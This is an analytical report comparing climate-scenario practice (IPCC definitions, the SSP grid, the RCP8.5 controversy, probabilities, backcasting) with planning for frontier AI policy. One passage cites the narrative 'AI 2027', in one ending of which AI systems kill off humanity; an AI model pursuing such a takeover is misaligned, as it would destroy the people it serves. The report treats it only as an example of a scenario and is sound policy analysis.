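# Scenarios and pathways: can a distinction from climate policy help governments plan for frontier AI?

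## Forecasts, scenarios and pathways: what the words mean

Governments are making policy for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, without knowing what those systems will be able to do once the policy is in force. Suppose a minister must decide this year whether developers need a licence to train their largest models, but passing the law and hiring staff to administer it will take three years. By then "frontier" will refer to different systems, and her advisers disagree about what those systems will be like.

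Forecasts help the minister less than she might hope. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gathered estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, put it one to four years away. Estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. A large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for a stricter milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task, which was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before. Even a firm number would leave the minister's question open. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event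 has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little from that about whether a given action would change the chance.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, makes the deeper objection that nobody can list all the events that matter, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of outcomes is open. That is probably too strong, because people can put odds on a broad class of events, such as AI accidents that cost more than a stated sum, without listing every way one could happen. But such odds don't help much in choosing between particular measures.

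Climate policy has a similar problem, because emissions in 2100 depend on population, prices, technology and decisions that governments have yet to make. Climate researchers describe several plausible futures without predicting which will occur, and they work out which actions would keep warming within a chosen limit. In one common usage, the descriptions are scenarios and the courses of action are pathways. This distinction needs to be clear before we can judge whether it would help in planning for frontier AI.

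### The IPCC's definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its three working groups cover the physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and mitigation, which means reducing emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air (Working Group III). Experts and governments review the drafts in three stages, and each working group then approves its summary for policymakers line by line, according to IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). The IPCC assesses scenarios that other researchers produce, and slides from its *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in AR6 and Subsequent Assessments* (2023) state that there are no "IPCC scenarios".

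The standard definitions are in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022), the glossary to Working Group III's part of the Sixth Assessment Report. Its editors define terms as the lead authors meant them in that report, and claim no authority beyond it.

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of what will happen or how likely something is to happen. The glossary has no entry for prediction and uses the word mainly to distinguish the other terms from it.

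A projection is "a potential future evolution of a quantity or set of quantities", often computed with a model, and it depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. For example, the IPCC's Synthesis Report gives a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900, in an intermediate emissions scenario, with a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C. In a very high emissions scenario, the best estimate is 4.4°C. Both projections can be sound even though the world will follow at most one of the two scenarios. The range around 2.7°C reflects uncertainty about how the climate would respond to those emissions, not about whether the emissions will occur.

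The glossary defines a scenario as "a plausible description of how the future may develop", built on a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, such as prices or the rate of technological change. A plausible future need not be likely, but its chance must not be negligible. Internal consistency means that the assumptions fit together. For example, an AI scenario in which chip production collapses while developers train ever larger models would need to include another source of computing power. The glossary also describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts", and the preface to the IPCC's *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) repeats this description. In climate modelling, a scenario is the input to a model and a projection is the output. Researchers compare other scenarios with a reference scenario, which often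 assumes no new policy.

A pathway is "the temporal evolution of natural and/or human systems towards a future state". Here the trouble starts.

### Where the IPCC's usage blurs

That definition covers natural processes as well as plans, and the next sentence of the entry broadens it further. "Pathways" can mean anything from "narratives of potential futures", which are scenarios under another name, to "solution-oriented decision-making processes", which a government might adopt as a way for society to work out how to reach its goals. The sub-entries are spread across this range. "Emission pathways" are modelled trajectories of global emissions, with no goal attached, while "adaptation pathways" are series of choices in which people trade short-term against long-term aims.

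The best-known pathways in climate research are scenarios. The Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how societies might develop over the century, and the IPCC glossary describes them as "scenario families". It also defines the older Representative Concentration Pathways, which set out future greenhouse gas levels, as "scenarios". Their designers called them pathways because they cared about the course over time as well as the end point, and the name doesn't imply that the end point is desirable.

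The choice between "scenario" and "pathway" is also partly habit. Working Group I wrote mostly of scenarios and Working Group III mostly of pathways, and the Synthesis Report used both terms, with five scenarios from the former and 1,202 categorised pathways from the latter. A data table from the IPCC (2025) links the "mitigation pathways" of Working Group III to the "emissions scenarios" of the other two groups. *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming*, an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief, refers to the model runs that hold warming to 1.5°C as "scenarios" when describing a chart and as "pathways" in the next sentence. Perhaps the oddest case is in the Synthesis Report, where "modelled pathways" that continue the policies in place at the end of 2020 lead to 3.2°C of warming by 2100, although no government has chosen that outcome as a goal.

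IPCC authors tried to separate the two terms for general readers. They reserved "scenario" for an outcome with a stated objective, as in "a 1.5°C scenario", and used "pathway" mostly for the different combinations of technologies and trajectories that would reach it. This differs from the glossary, whose definition of a scenario includes no goal. Energy researchers still mix the terms. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, describe a method that generates "internally consistent pathways", although internal consistency is the glossary's test for a scenario. A simulated panel of stakeholders then selects the pathway it prefers, as if choosing a plan.

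### A working distinction

Official usage doesn't separate the two terms cleanly, but we can draw a clear distinction from it. A scenario is an answer to "what if?", while a pathway is an answer to "how do we get there?". From here on, this report uses "pathway" narrowly, to mean a dated sequence of actions leading to a chosen target, although the SSPs keep their name because it is widely used. Scenarios and pathways differ in what the author fixes before starting, and therefore in how they can fail.

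| Term | Question | Fixed in advance | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will happen? | The evidence so far | Events turn out otherwise, or the odds prove badly calibrated |
| Projection | What follows from these assumptions? | The assumptions | A fault in the model |
| Scenario | What if? | Assumptions about driving forces | A contradiction, or a future nobody can find plausible |
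| Pathway | How do we get there? | The target | Steps that miss the target, or that nobody is able to take |

Unlike a pathway, a scenario does not have to lead to an outcome that somebody wants, and a good set of scenarios will usually include some that nobody wants.

The first hard case is the mitigation scenario, which the glossary defines as a description of how the studied system responds when governments implement mitigation policies. It is a scenario even though it includes policy, because it describes what would happen to emissions if those measures were in force. In other model runs, the modeller fixes a limit on warming and the model searches for a set of changes that stays within it, typically the cheapest. Such a run counts as a pathway because it describes how to reach a goal, though with little policy detail. Many of these models use a carbon price as a proxy for the level of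 policy effort, in place of laws that nobody has drafted. A scenario and a pathway can therefore have identical emissions curves, and a reader cannot tell from the curve which is which.

A national net-zero plan contains both a pathway and a scenario. Its target, dates and measures form the pathway. Its assumptions about population, fuel prices and the cost of technology, which the government does not decide, form the scenario. If those assumptions prove wrong, the plan can fail even though the government takes every step on time. In some scenarios, no pathway reaches the target. The IPCC found, with medium confidence, that slow technological change, high population growth and a fragmented world, as in the third of the SSPs, may make it infeasible to limit warming to 2°C. The distinction still holds if one applies it to the parts of a document rather than the whole.

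The distinction is harder to apply to stories of AI catastrophe. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a dated narrative of rapid AI progress, and in one of its two endings AI systems kill off humanity. Although it includes dates and actions, it is not a pathway to that ending, because no one has chosen the ending as a target. It is less clear whether it is a scenario or a forecast. Sarma and colleagues count it among the "aggressive timeline forecasts" and note that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. To interpret that change, readers need to know whether *AI 2027* is meant as a forecast or a scenario, because such a revision counts against a forecast but not against a scenario whose events are still consistent and possible.

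Such stories also affect the world they describe. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses rival accounts of AI risk as "sociotechnical imaginaries", the sociologist Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of the future that steer funding, institutions and regulation. A description can even become a target. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, but the semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps on it, and Gordon Moore came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same text may therefore start as a scenario and end up being used as a pathway, so its label has to depend on how people are using it at the time. A catastrophe story, used with care, is an ordinary scenario. *Dark Speculation* cites the United States' Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which insurers must evaluate attacks that have never occurred and assign projected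 losses to them.

### What AI researchers have borrowed so far

Several groups have drawn on climate practice for their work on AI, in different ways. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, names the SSPs as one of four models for its AI scenarios. Sarma and colleagues liken AGI forecasting to "early-stage climate projection". Their comparison is partly a warning, since they mean a field with high stakes, poorly constrained dynamics and events too rare to give forecasters regular feedback.

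Other work on AI borrows institutions or lessons from climate policy without depending on the distinction between scenarios and pathways. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would synthesise independent risk models for AI. They also noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and they expected AI developers to push in the same direction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, to argue that comprehensive evidence can show governments when to act. The review estimated that inaction would lead to long-term losses of 5 percent of GDP a year, or up to 20 percent with wider damages included.

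Writing on AI has picked up this loose vocabulary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that researchers should model AI futures as "branching sociotechnical pathways", using the word to mean possible courses of events. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out "scenarios" for how states might respond to advanced AI and, in the same passage, calls for "detailed plans that might actually work". The same government response can be a scenario or a plan, depending on whether the reader is expecting it or choosing it.

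No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to propose using the distinction between scenarios and pathways to organise planning for frontier AI. This report therefore assembles the argument for doing so from its parts, and the whole should not be attributed to any single author.

### Five premises

The argument is that governments should describe a range of AI futures, choose a target separately, work out a course of action towards it, and check that course against each of the futures. It rests on five premises:

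1. Researchers can describe AI futures without assuming the policy under test.
2. There is a measurable target that the relevant actors could agree on.
3. The descriptions stay valid long enough to plan with.
4. Governments can revise their plans on evidence in time.
5. Keeping description and plan apart improves decisions.

Scenarios need to be free of policy so that analysts can use them for stress tests, which check how one policy would perform in each of several scenarios. If a scenario already contains a licensing regime, a minister learns little from it about whether to create one. Climate researchers leave climate policy out of the SSPs and add it afterwards as a separate set of assumptions. This separation may be harder for AI. One of the nine core parameters behind CFG's scenarios is itself a policy outcome, a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions to restrict the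 most advanced models.

A pathway, by definition, leads to a target. Climate policy can set its target in degrees of warming or as net-zero CO2 emissions, where human removals balance human emissions over a specified period. "Safe AI" has no such agreed unit, whereas the disputes in climate policy are about how to count. A government could choose a more modest target, such as a working inspectorate by a given date, but it would then have to show that reaching this target brings the safety people wanted from it. Without any agreed target, a government could still use scenarios to test individual measures, but it would have no pathway to test.

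A plan needs scenarios that stay valid long enough to be used, and it needs to be revisable in time, but it can meet one requirement and not the other. A scenario that is obsolete before a licensing law takes effect cannot help with that law, however carefully it was built. A government can revise its plan in time only if a new measure's lead time, from decision to taking effect, is shorter than the gap between the first usable warning and the harm. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment but concede that on the shortest timelines, events may overtake much of the preparation they describe.

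The last premise is that the distinction is worth the trouble, which could be false even if the distinction is workable for AI. The IPCC's record casts some doubt on this premise. The IPCC used the two words loosely through a whole assessment cycle, and governments still adopted climate targets and wrote plans. The separation may never have helped them much, or perhaps it helped even without the vocabulary, because an emissions scenario and a national plan differ enough in practice that few officials confuse them.

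## How climate researchers build scenarios, and why they attach no odds

The first of the five premises is modelled on the Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSPs), which leave out climate policy. To judge whether that practice could work for AI, we need to know how climate researchers separated policy from the pathways and how complete the separation is. We also need to know why they decline to say how likely each scenario is, since a minister choosing between measures would presumably want that information.

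### From a storyline to a temperature

Large teams of experts began by writing five storylines, which Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017) summarise in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*. The teams wanted the storylines to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with warming (adaptation). In SSP1, "sustainability", both are easy, and in SSP3, "regional rivalry", both are hard. SSP4, "inequality", combines easy mitigation with hard adaptation, because a well-connected part of the world has advanced technology while most people stay poor. SSP5, "fossil-fuelled development", combines hard mitigation with easy adaptation, because the world is rich and well educated but burns a great deal of coal, oil and gas. In SSP2, "middle of the road", trends continue much as before.

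Storylines written in prose can include driving forces that models handle badly, such as nationalism or the strength of institutions. Groups of five to ten experts turned each storyline into a table of model inputs, describing in words how fast technologies would improve, how much fossil fuel would be available and how lifestyles would change. This step involves a lot of judgement that most users of the finished scenarios never see.

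Demographers and economists then supplied numbers for each storyline. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 but 12.6 billion in SSP3. Average income per person approaches $140,000 a year in SSP5 and stays around $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars. The numbers also had to be consistent with the rest of the storyline. In the demographers' model, fertility depends strongly on how much schooling women receive, so SSP3, in which investment in education declines, could not also have a small population.

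Six modelling teams then put the population and income figures into integrated assessment models, computer programs that link the economy, energy, land use and emissions. They calculated how much energy people would use, which fuels would supply it and how much greenhouse gas would result. With no new climate policy, annual CO2 emissions in 2100 ranged from about 25 billion tonnes to more than 120 billion. For each storyline, the teams picked one run as the "marker" that other researchers should use. A marker is meant to represent its storyline well, but Riahi and colleagues warn that it is not a median or central estimate. The other runs show how much the results depend on the choice of model.

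In the last step, researchers put the emissions, but not the storyline, into a climate model. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and speaks here for the people who run such models, points out in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that a climate model responds to emissions regardless of whether the economic blocs that produced them were cooperative or hostile. Since many different societies could produce the same emissions, researchers who study floods or harvests can combine one climate projection with several storylines to examine how the same warming would affect a rich world and a poor one.

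The scenarios leave out both new climate policy and the damage that warming would do to the economy. Impact researchers add the damage later, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The drawback is that the economy in SSP5 grows for a century as if warming did it no harm.

### The grid, and climate policy as a separate layer

To add climate policy, researchers combine the five storylines with levels of radiative forcing in a grid, with storylines as columns and forcing levels in 2100 as rows. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences have caused since pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). The main rows are 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 W/m², the levels of the older Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Without new climate policy, the five storylines lead to between 5.0 and 8.7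 W/m², so every cell below about 5 W/m² needs some climate policy.

The label SSP2-4.5 names one cell in this grid. "SSP2" is the middle-of-the-road storyline, and "4.5" is the forcing in 2100, in W/m². McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, note that some readers mistake the number for a temperature. Without added climate policy, SSP2 leads to about 6.5 W/m², so the modellers add enough policy to cut the forcing by about 2 W/m². The result is the 2.7°C of warming that the IPCC gives for its intermediate scenario. In the terms of the previous section, SSP2 is the "what if?" and 4.5 W/m² is an end point set for the model, though no government ever adopted it as a goal.

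A forcing level fixes how far the world must cut emissions, but not who cuts them, when or by what means. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues, 2014) proposed "shared policy assumptions" to specify these details. Each set describes the goals of climate policy, its measures, such as a carbon tax or an emissions market, and the obstacles to it, such as countries that stay outside an agreement. Because the forcing level, which is the row of the grid, already fixes the global emissions goal, the paper also defined a reduced version that leaves this goal out. Researchers can vary that version while holding the storyline and the forcing level constant, which makes policy a third axis of the grid.

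This axis helps researchers compare results. Suppose one team finds that reaching 4.5 W/m² is cheap and another finds it expensive. If the first assumed a single world carbon market and the second assumed different national schemes, the difference in cost may have little to do with technology. Readers can see that the policies differ if each team states its policy assumptions separately from its other assumptions.

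When Riahi and colleagues filled in the grid, they gave each storyline its own policy assumptions.

| Storyline | Cutting emissions | Coping with warming | Global cooperation on climate policy | Could models reach 2.6 W/m²? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 Sustainability | Easy | Easy | From 2020 | Yes |
| SSP2 Middle of the road | Medium | Medium | Phased in, 2020–2040 | Yes |
| SSP3 Regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | Richer regions join 2020–2040, poorer ones 2030–2050 | No |
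| SSP4 Inequality | Easy | Hard | From 2020 | Yes |
| SSP5 Fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easy | Phased in, 2020–2040 | Yes, except in one model |

Under SSP3, no modeling team found a way to reach 2.6 W/m², the level that roughly corresponds to 2°C of warming. A model can fail to find a solution because it runs out of ways to cut emissions, because new technologies can spread only so fast, or because the carbon price rises too high for the equations to be solved. Riahi and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign of higher risk, not as proof that the goal is impossible in the real world. They also note that a model can find a solution that would be politically infeasible.

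The empty cell also shows that researchers cannot fully separate climate policy from the description of a world, because the two must form a coherent story. Researchers chose the policy assumptions partly to reinforce the difficulty that each storyline already described. SSP3 therefore has slow technological progress from its storyline and late, patchy climate policy from its policy layer, and a reader who sees only that the models failed cannot tell how much each contributed. Researchers could rerun SSP3 with the prompt global cooperation of SSP1, but a world of resurgent nationalism in which every country cooperates on climate from the start may not be internally consistent.

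Kriegler and colleagues say that storylines must exclude climate policy but should include other policies that strongly affect emissions, such as those on energy security or trade. They sort policies by purpose, so whether a storyline includes a subsidy for wind farms would depend on why the government pays it.

### The scenario set of April 2026

The IPCC's last assessment used the scenarios built on this grid. Their successors appeared in April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026). CMIP7 is the seventh phase of a programme in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Its seven scenarios have names that describe their emissions. The warming figures below come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), for which Hausfather ran the final emissions data through 841 versions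 of a simple climate model. Brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Scenario | Storyline | What happens | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | High emissions to mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | SSP2 | The policies in force in 2025 continue | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
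| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Stronger policy after a delay, net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | SSP2 | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | Warming passes 1.5°C by a wider margin, then large-scale CO2 removal lowers it | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | SSP1 | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Every scenario in the newest set includes climate policy. Earlier sets had a baseline without it, to show what policy could achieve. Gavin Schmidt argues that after years of actual policy, "business" is no longer "usual", and that ranges built on current policies, aspirations and possible backsliding are now more useful. The Medium scenario includes only measures that governments have put into effect, not pledges that no policy supports. This matters for the first premise, because the storylines still leave climate policy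 out but the scenarios that most people will use now include it. Anyone who wants to copy the climate researchers' separation for AI should therefore copy the storylines and the grid, not the newest scenarios.

The authors asked for a High scenario "as high as plausible" and a Very Low one "as low as plausible". They use "plausible" in its usual sense of having a non-negligible chance, and they call plausibility a subjective judgement. Their judgement that the High scenario is plausible assumes that climate change does no damage, which is least realistic in that scenario. In the High scenario, the world also burns far more fossil fuel than its known reserves contain. Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. The amount burned stays within estimates of total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those that are too expensive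 to extract now. For the low end, the authors asked modelling teams how fast technology and policy could realistically change before 2030. They accept that the future may fall outside the range of scenarios.

In the earlier grid, only SSP5 reached 8.5 W/m². People in SSP5 are rich and well able to adapt, so researchers had no standard case of extreme warming in a poor and divided world. For the new High scenario, the teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 could produce similar emissions, and they chose SSP3 because its people would find it hardest to cope.

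Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for any of the seven scenarios. They acknowledge recent attempts to produce probabilistic emissions projections, but say that these need methodological choices and subjective judgements that are "not widely shared across the community". They leave likelihood to later research on the finished scenarios. They do expect the two extremes to be less likely than the scenarios between them, because those extremes rest on assumptions that push the limits of what is plausible, but they warn against reading Medium as the most likely outcome. The history of one older scenario suggests that such warnings achieve little.

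### What happened to RCP8.5

After the IPCC's 2007 assessment, researchers wanted to replace scenarios that dated from the 1990s. Climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010, which left too little time to write storylines first. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, describes how researchers instead chose four levels of forcing, took one published route to each, and left the social and economic detail for later. These four routes were the RCPs. The highest, RCP8.5, was at around the 90th percentile of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. The RCPs' developers attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the four.

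Extreme scenarios are useful in climate modelling. A large change in temperature stands out from natural variation, so its effects are easier to detect. The IPCC's last assessment described the world at 3°C and 4°C of warming by averaging model runs that reached those levels. Gavin Schmidt says that in practice only SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, produced enough of these runs. For such purposes, it hardly matters whether the emissions are likely or how they came about.

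Other readers took RCP8.5 for the future that would follow if governments did nothing. The developers contributed to this reading by describing it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it lay at the high end of the business-as-usual range, and Keywan Riahi, the lead author, later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four without climate policy, so it looked like the natural reference scenario for the other three. Its designers had warned against this use because each RCP rested on different assumptions about population, the economy and technology, so subtracting RCP4.5 from RCP8.5 does not give the effect of climate policy. The storylines that would have allowed a proper comparison arrived in 2017, about five years late, and by then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

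That year Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published the best-known critique. According to McSweeney and colleagues, they estimated that RCP8.5 needed coal use to reach about five times its current level by 2100, and called such an expansion "exceptionally unlikely". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They warned that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme impacts could make the problem seem out of control and lead to defeatism, in a passage quoted in a reader comment on Gavin Schmidt's *BAU wow wow* (2020). Pielke and Ritchie went further in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), calling the misuse of outdated scenarios "pervasive and consequential".

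In the April 2026 paper, Van Vuuren and colleagues state that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The following month President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that the paper was not its work. Even if it had been, the announcement would have been mistaken, because a scenario is not a forecast.

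Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that RCP8.5 was never plausible, which is a valid criticism of a scenario. He would judge a scenario by the theory and evidence available when it was written, and he thinks RCP8.5 failed that test from the start. It required about five times the world's proven coal reserves, and it assumed that solar power would stop getting cheaper at its usual pace, although costs had been falling for decades. On this view, climate policy doesn't deserve credit for averting RCP8.5, because that scenario was never going to happen.

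In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) concede that the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5. Hausfather also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read it as business as usual. But they maintain that progress has been real. The average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's database leads to about 3.5°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C in the preliminary version of the new Medium scenario. They therefore credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium, and attribute the rest to RCP8.5 having been unlikely from the start.

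The 0.7°C figure depends on treating the average of published scenarios as the course the world was on, which nobody can check. Pielke objects that the assumption of a return to coal affects the whole set of older scenarios, so their average would be too high as well. That seems overstated, because Hausfather found that in some no-policy runs of SSP1 and SSP4, coal use in 2100 was about the same as today's. Estimates from outside the set also weaken the objection. Before the Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency and the research project Climate Action Tracker expected warming of 3.5°C and 3.6°C respectively, and Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies has since fallen to 2.6°C.

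Pielke has a stronger case about 2011, though there is evidence on both sides. Global coal use had grown by nearly half in the previous decade, which made continued growth look realistic for some years ahead but did not make a century of growth realistic. How much credit policy deserves also depends on what counts as policy. Pielke treats cheaper solar power as the continuation of an old trend, while Hausfather and colleagues trace that trend to public research in the United States, subsidies in Germany and Japan, and Chinese investment.

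Emissions lower than those in the retired SSP5-8.5 scenario could still lead to similar temperatures if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, or if warming releases more carbon from soils and permafrost. The range for the new High scenario extends to 4.4°C, not far below Hausfather's central estimate of 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

### The argument over probabilities

The ranges in the table of scenarios are odds on the climate's response, and what is missing is the chance of the emissions themselves. Hausfather estimates that warming has about a 25 percent chance of passing 4°C by 2150 in the Medium scenario and about a 60 percent chance in the High one. Suppose that these were the only two possible futures, and that High had probability *w*. The overall chance of passing 4°C would then be

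0.25 × (1 − *w*) + 0.60 × *w* = 0.25 + 0.35*w*.

Someone who gives High a 10 percent chance gets 28.5 percent, and someone who gives it a 40 percent chance gets 39 percent. A person with no view on *w* still knows that the answer lies between 25 and 60 percent, which would be enough for some decisions.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2001 about whether experts should supply *w*. The IPCC had just published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities, and the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*. He argued that policymakers cannot judge how serious a risk is without some idea of how likely it is. If the experts don't estimate the odds, he warned, users who know less will do it themselves, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities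 in the natural sciences rest on repeated observation, whereas a society's future happens once and depends on choices people have yet to make. They argued that expert odds on such a future would make opinions look more precise than they are.

Experience since then partly supports both sides. RCP8.5 looks like the outcome Schneider feared, since it came with no stated likelihood and many readers treated it as the expected future. Gavin Schmidt reports that consultants and banks have also used the later scenarios as if they were real predictions, and that people planning for adaptation have often assumed that particular ones were the most likely. Pielke is already doing the same with the new set, proposing to treat the span from Medium-to-Low to Medium as the equivalent of a reference range. Still, RCP8.5 is imperfect evidence for Schneider, because its developers contributed to the misreading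 by calling it "business as usual". A clearer label might have prevented some of the misreading without any probabilities.

The probabilities that people did estimate give some support to Grübler and Nakicenovic. In 2019 Hausfather reported two estimates for RCP8.5. Energy experts gave it a 5 percent chance among all possible futures without climate policy. A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35 percent chance that the world would exceed it by the end of the century. The experts were judging a scenario, while the study gave the chance of passing a level, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. But the experts' assumption of no climate policy makes the gap harder to explain, because it should have raised their estimate. In 2026 leading scenario researchers called emissions on that scale implausible, so a planner who had relied on the 35 percent estimate would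 have given them too much weight.

The structure of the scenarios gives some information about likelihood, even without a survey of experts. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the RCPs, told Hausfather that many combinations of population, growth and technology lead to about 6 or 7 W/m². Reaching 8.5 takes several extreme assumptions at once, such as very rapid economic growth and heavy reliance on fossil fuels. This suggests that the middle of the range is more likely than the top, but the inference holds only if the driving forces are reasonably independent, and in a coherent storyline they usually aren't.

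The objection to probabilities has narrowed since 2001. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to produce odds on social futures, not that such odds are meaningless. They cite probabilistic projections by Liu and Raftery (2021), Moore and colleagues (2022) and Rennert and colleagues (2022). Methods in this field include extending past trends statistically, asking experts, and simulating how public opinion and policy respond to each other, and there is no settled way to choose among them. The IPCC attached no likelihood to the scenarios in its 2021 report, but noted there that the likelihood of the highest ones was considered low.

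One part of the older objection still holds, because emissions depend on decisions that the scenarios are supposed to inform. If governments jointly setting climate policy read that weak policy has a 70 percent chance, that is a forecast of their own behaviour, and they could prove it wrong by acting. A town deciding how high to build its sea wall has no influence on world emissions, so other people's climate policy is another uncertainty for the town, and odds on it would help. The same distinction applies to AI. A minister in a small country, with little influence on what the leading developers build, is in a position like the town's, while a government that can regulate those developers is partly choosing which scenario comes about.

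### When the odds matter

How much a planner loses by having no agreed odds depends on the decision. Suppose the minister could spend $2 million preparing a response to a certain kind of AI accident, and the preparation would avoid a loss of $100 million if the accident happened. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of the accident is above 2 percent, because the expected saving is then more than $2 million. In general, the break-even chance is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it avoids.

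One of her advisers puts the chance at 10 percent and another at 40 percent. Preparing would cost her 2 and save her an average of 10 by the first estimate or 40 by the second. Both advisers should therefore tell her to prepare, so she doesn't need to decide which estimate is right.

Now suppose preparing costs 20. The break-even chance rises to 20 percent, between the two advisers' estimates. The first adviser expects spending 20 to save 10 and should advise against it, while the second expects it to save 40 and should advise in favour. The decision now depends on whose estimate is used, and a set of scenarios without odds cannot resolve that disagreement.

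The break-even chance also depends on how well the preparation works. If the measure that costs 2 avoids only a tenth of the loss, it saves 10 instead of 100, and the break-even chance is again 20 percent. The minister may therefore learn more from stress-testing the measure, which requires no odds on the scenarios, than from asking her advisers to refine their forecasts.

The word "plausible" only partly helps the minister answer the remaining question. A non-negligible chance could be 1 percent or 10 percent, and in the first example she should prepare at 10 percent but not at 1. This vagueness matters less the cheaper the measure is relative to the loss.

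Even the choice between cheap measures can depend on the odds, because they may compete for the same people. Suppose her staff have time for only one of two measures, each costing 2. One avoids a loss of 100 if AI progress is fast, and the other avoids a loss of 30 if it is slow. If fast progress has a 10 percent chance, the first saves 10 on average and the second saves 27. At 40 percent, the first saves 40 and the second saves 18. Both advisers agree that each measure is worth its cost but disagree about which one she should choose.

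## How climate policy turns a target into a pathway

To build a pathway, a minister would start with the outcome she wants and work out what has to happen first, so she needs a target before she needs probabilities. Climate policy has an unusually convenient target. The second of the five premises requires a similar one for AI, so we need to know what makes the climate target work and how much it has helped planners in practice.

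### Working backwards from a goal

Energy planners usually project demand and then work out how to supply it. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Amory Lovins and other advocates of "soft energy paths" did the reverse. They began with experts' description of a desirable future and then analysed how feasible it was, as Wilson, Tansey and Leroy explain in *Integrated Backcasting*. John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). In backcasting, the analyst sets policy goals and then determines how a government could meet them.

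In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The method suits such long periods because people can choose what will replace today's cars and power stations. Most of those in use five years from now already exist, so past trends are a fair guide to them, but over fifty years owners will replace nearly all the cars and most of the power stations.

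Suppose a country wants no emissions from cars in 2050, and a car stays on the road for about 15 years. The last new petrol car must be sold by 2035. Carmakers need several years to convert their factories, and drivers need chargers, so the law that ends petrol sales has to pass well before that, perhaps by 2028. The planner derives each date from the one after it. A forward projection of car sales might never produce the 2035 date, because it doesn't start from the 2050 target.

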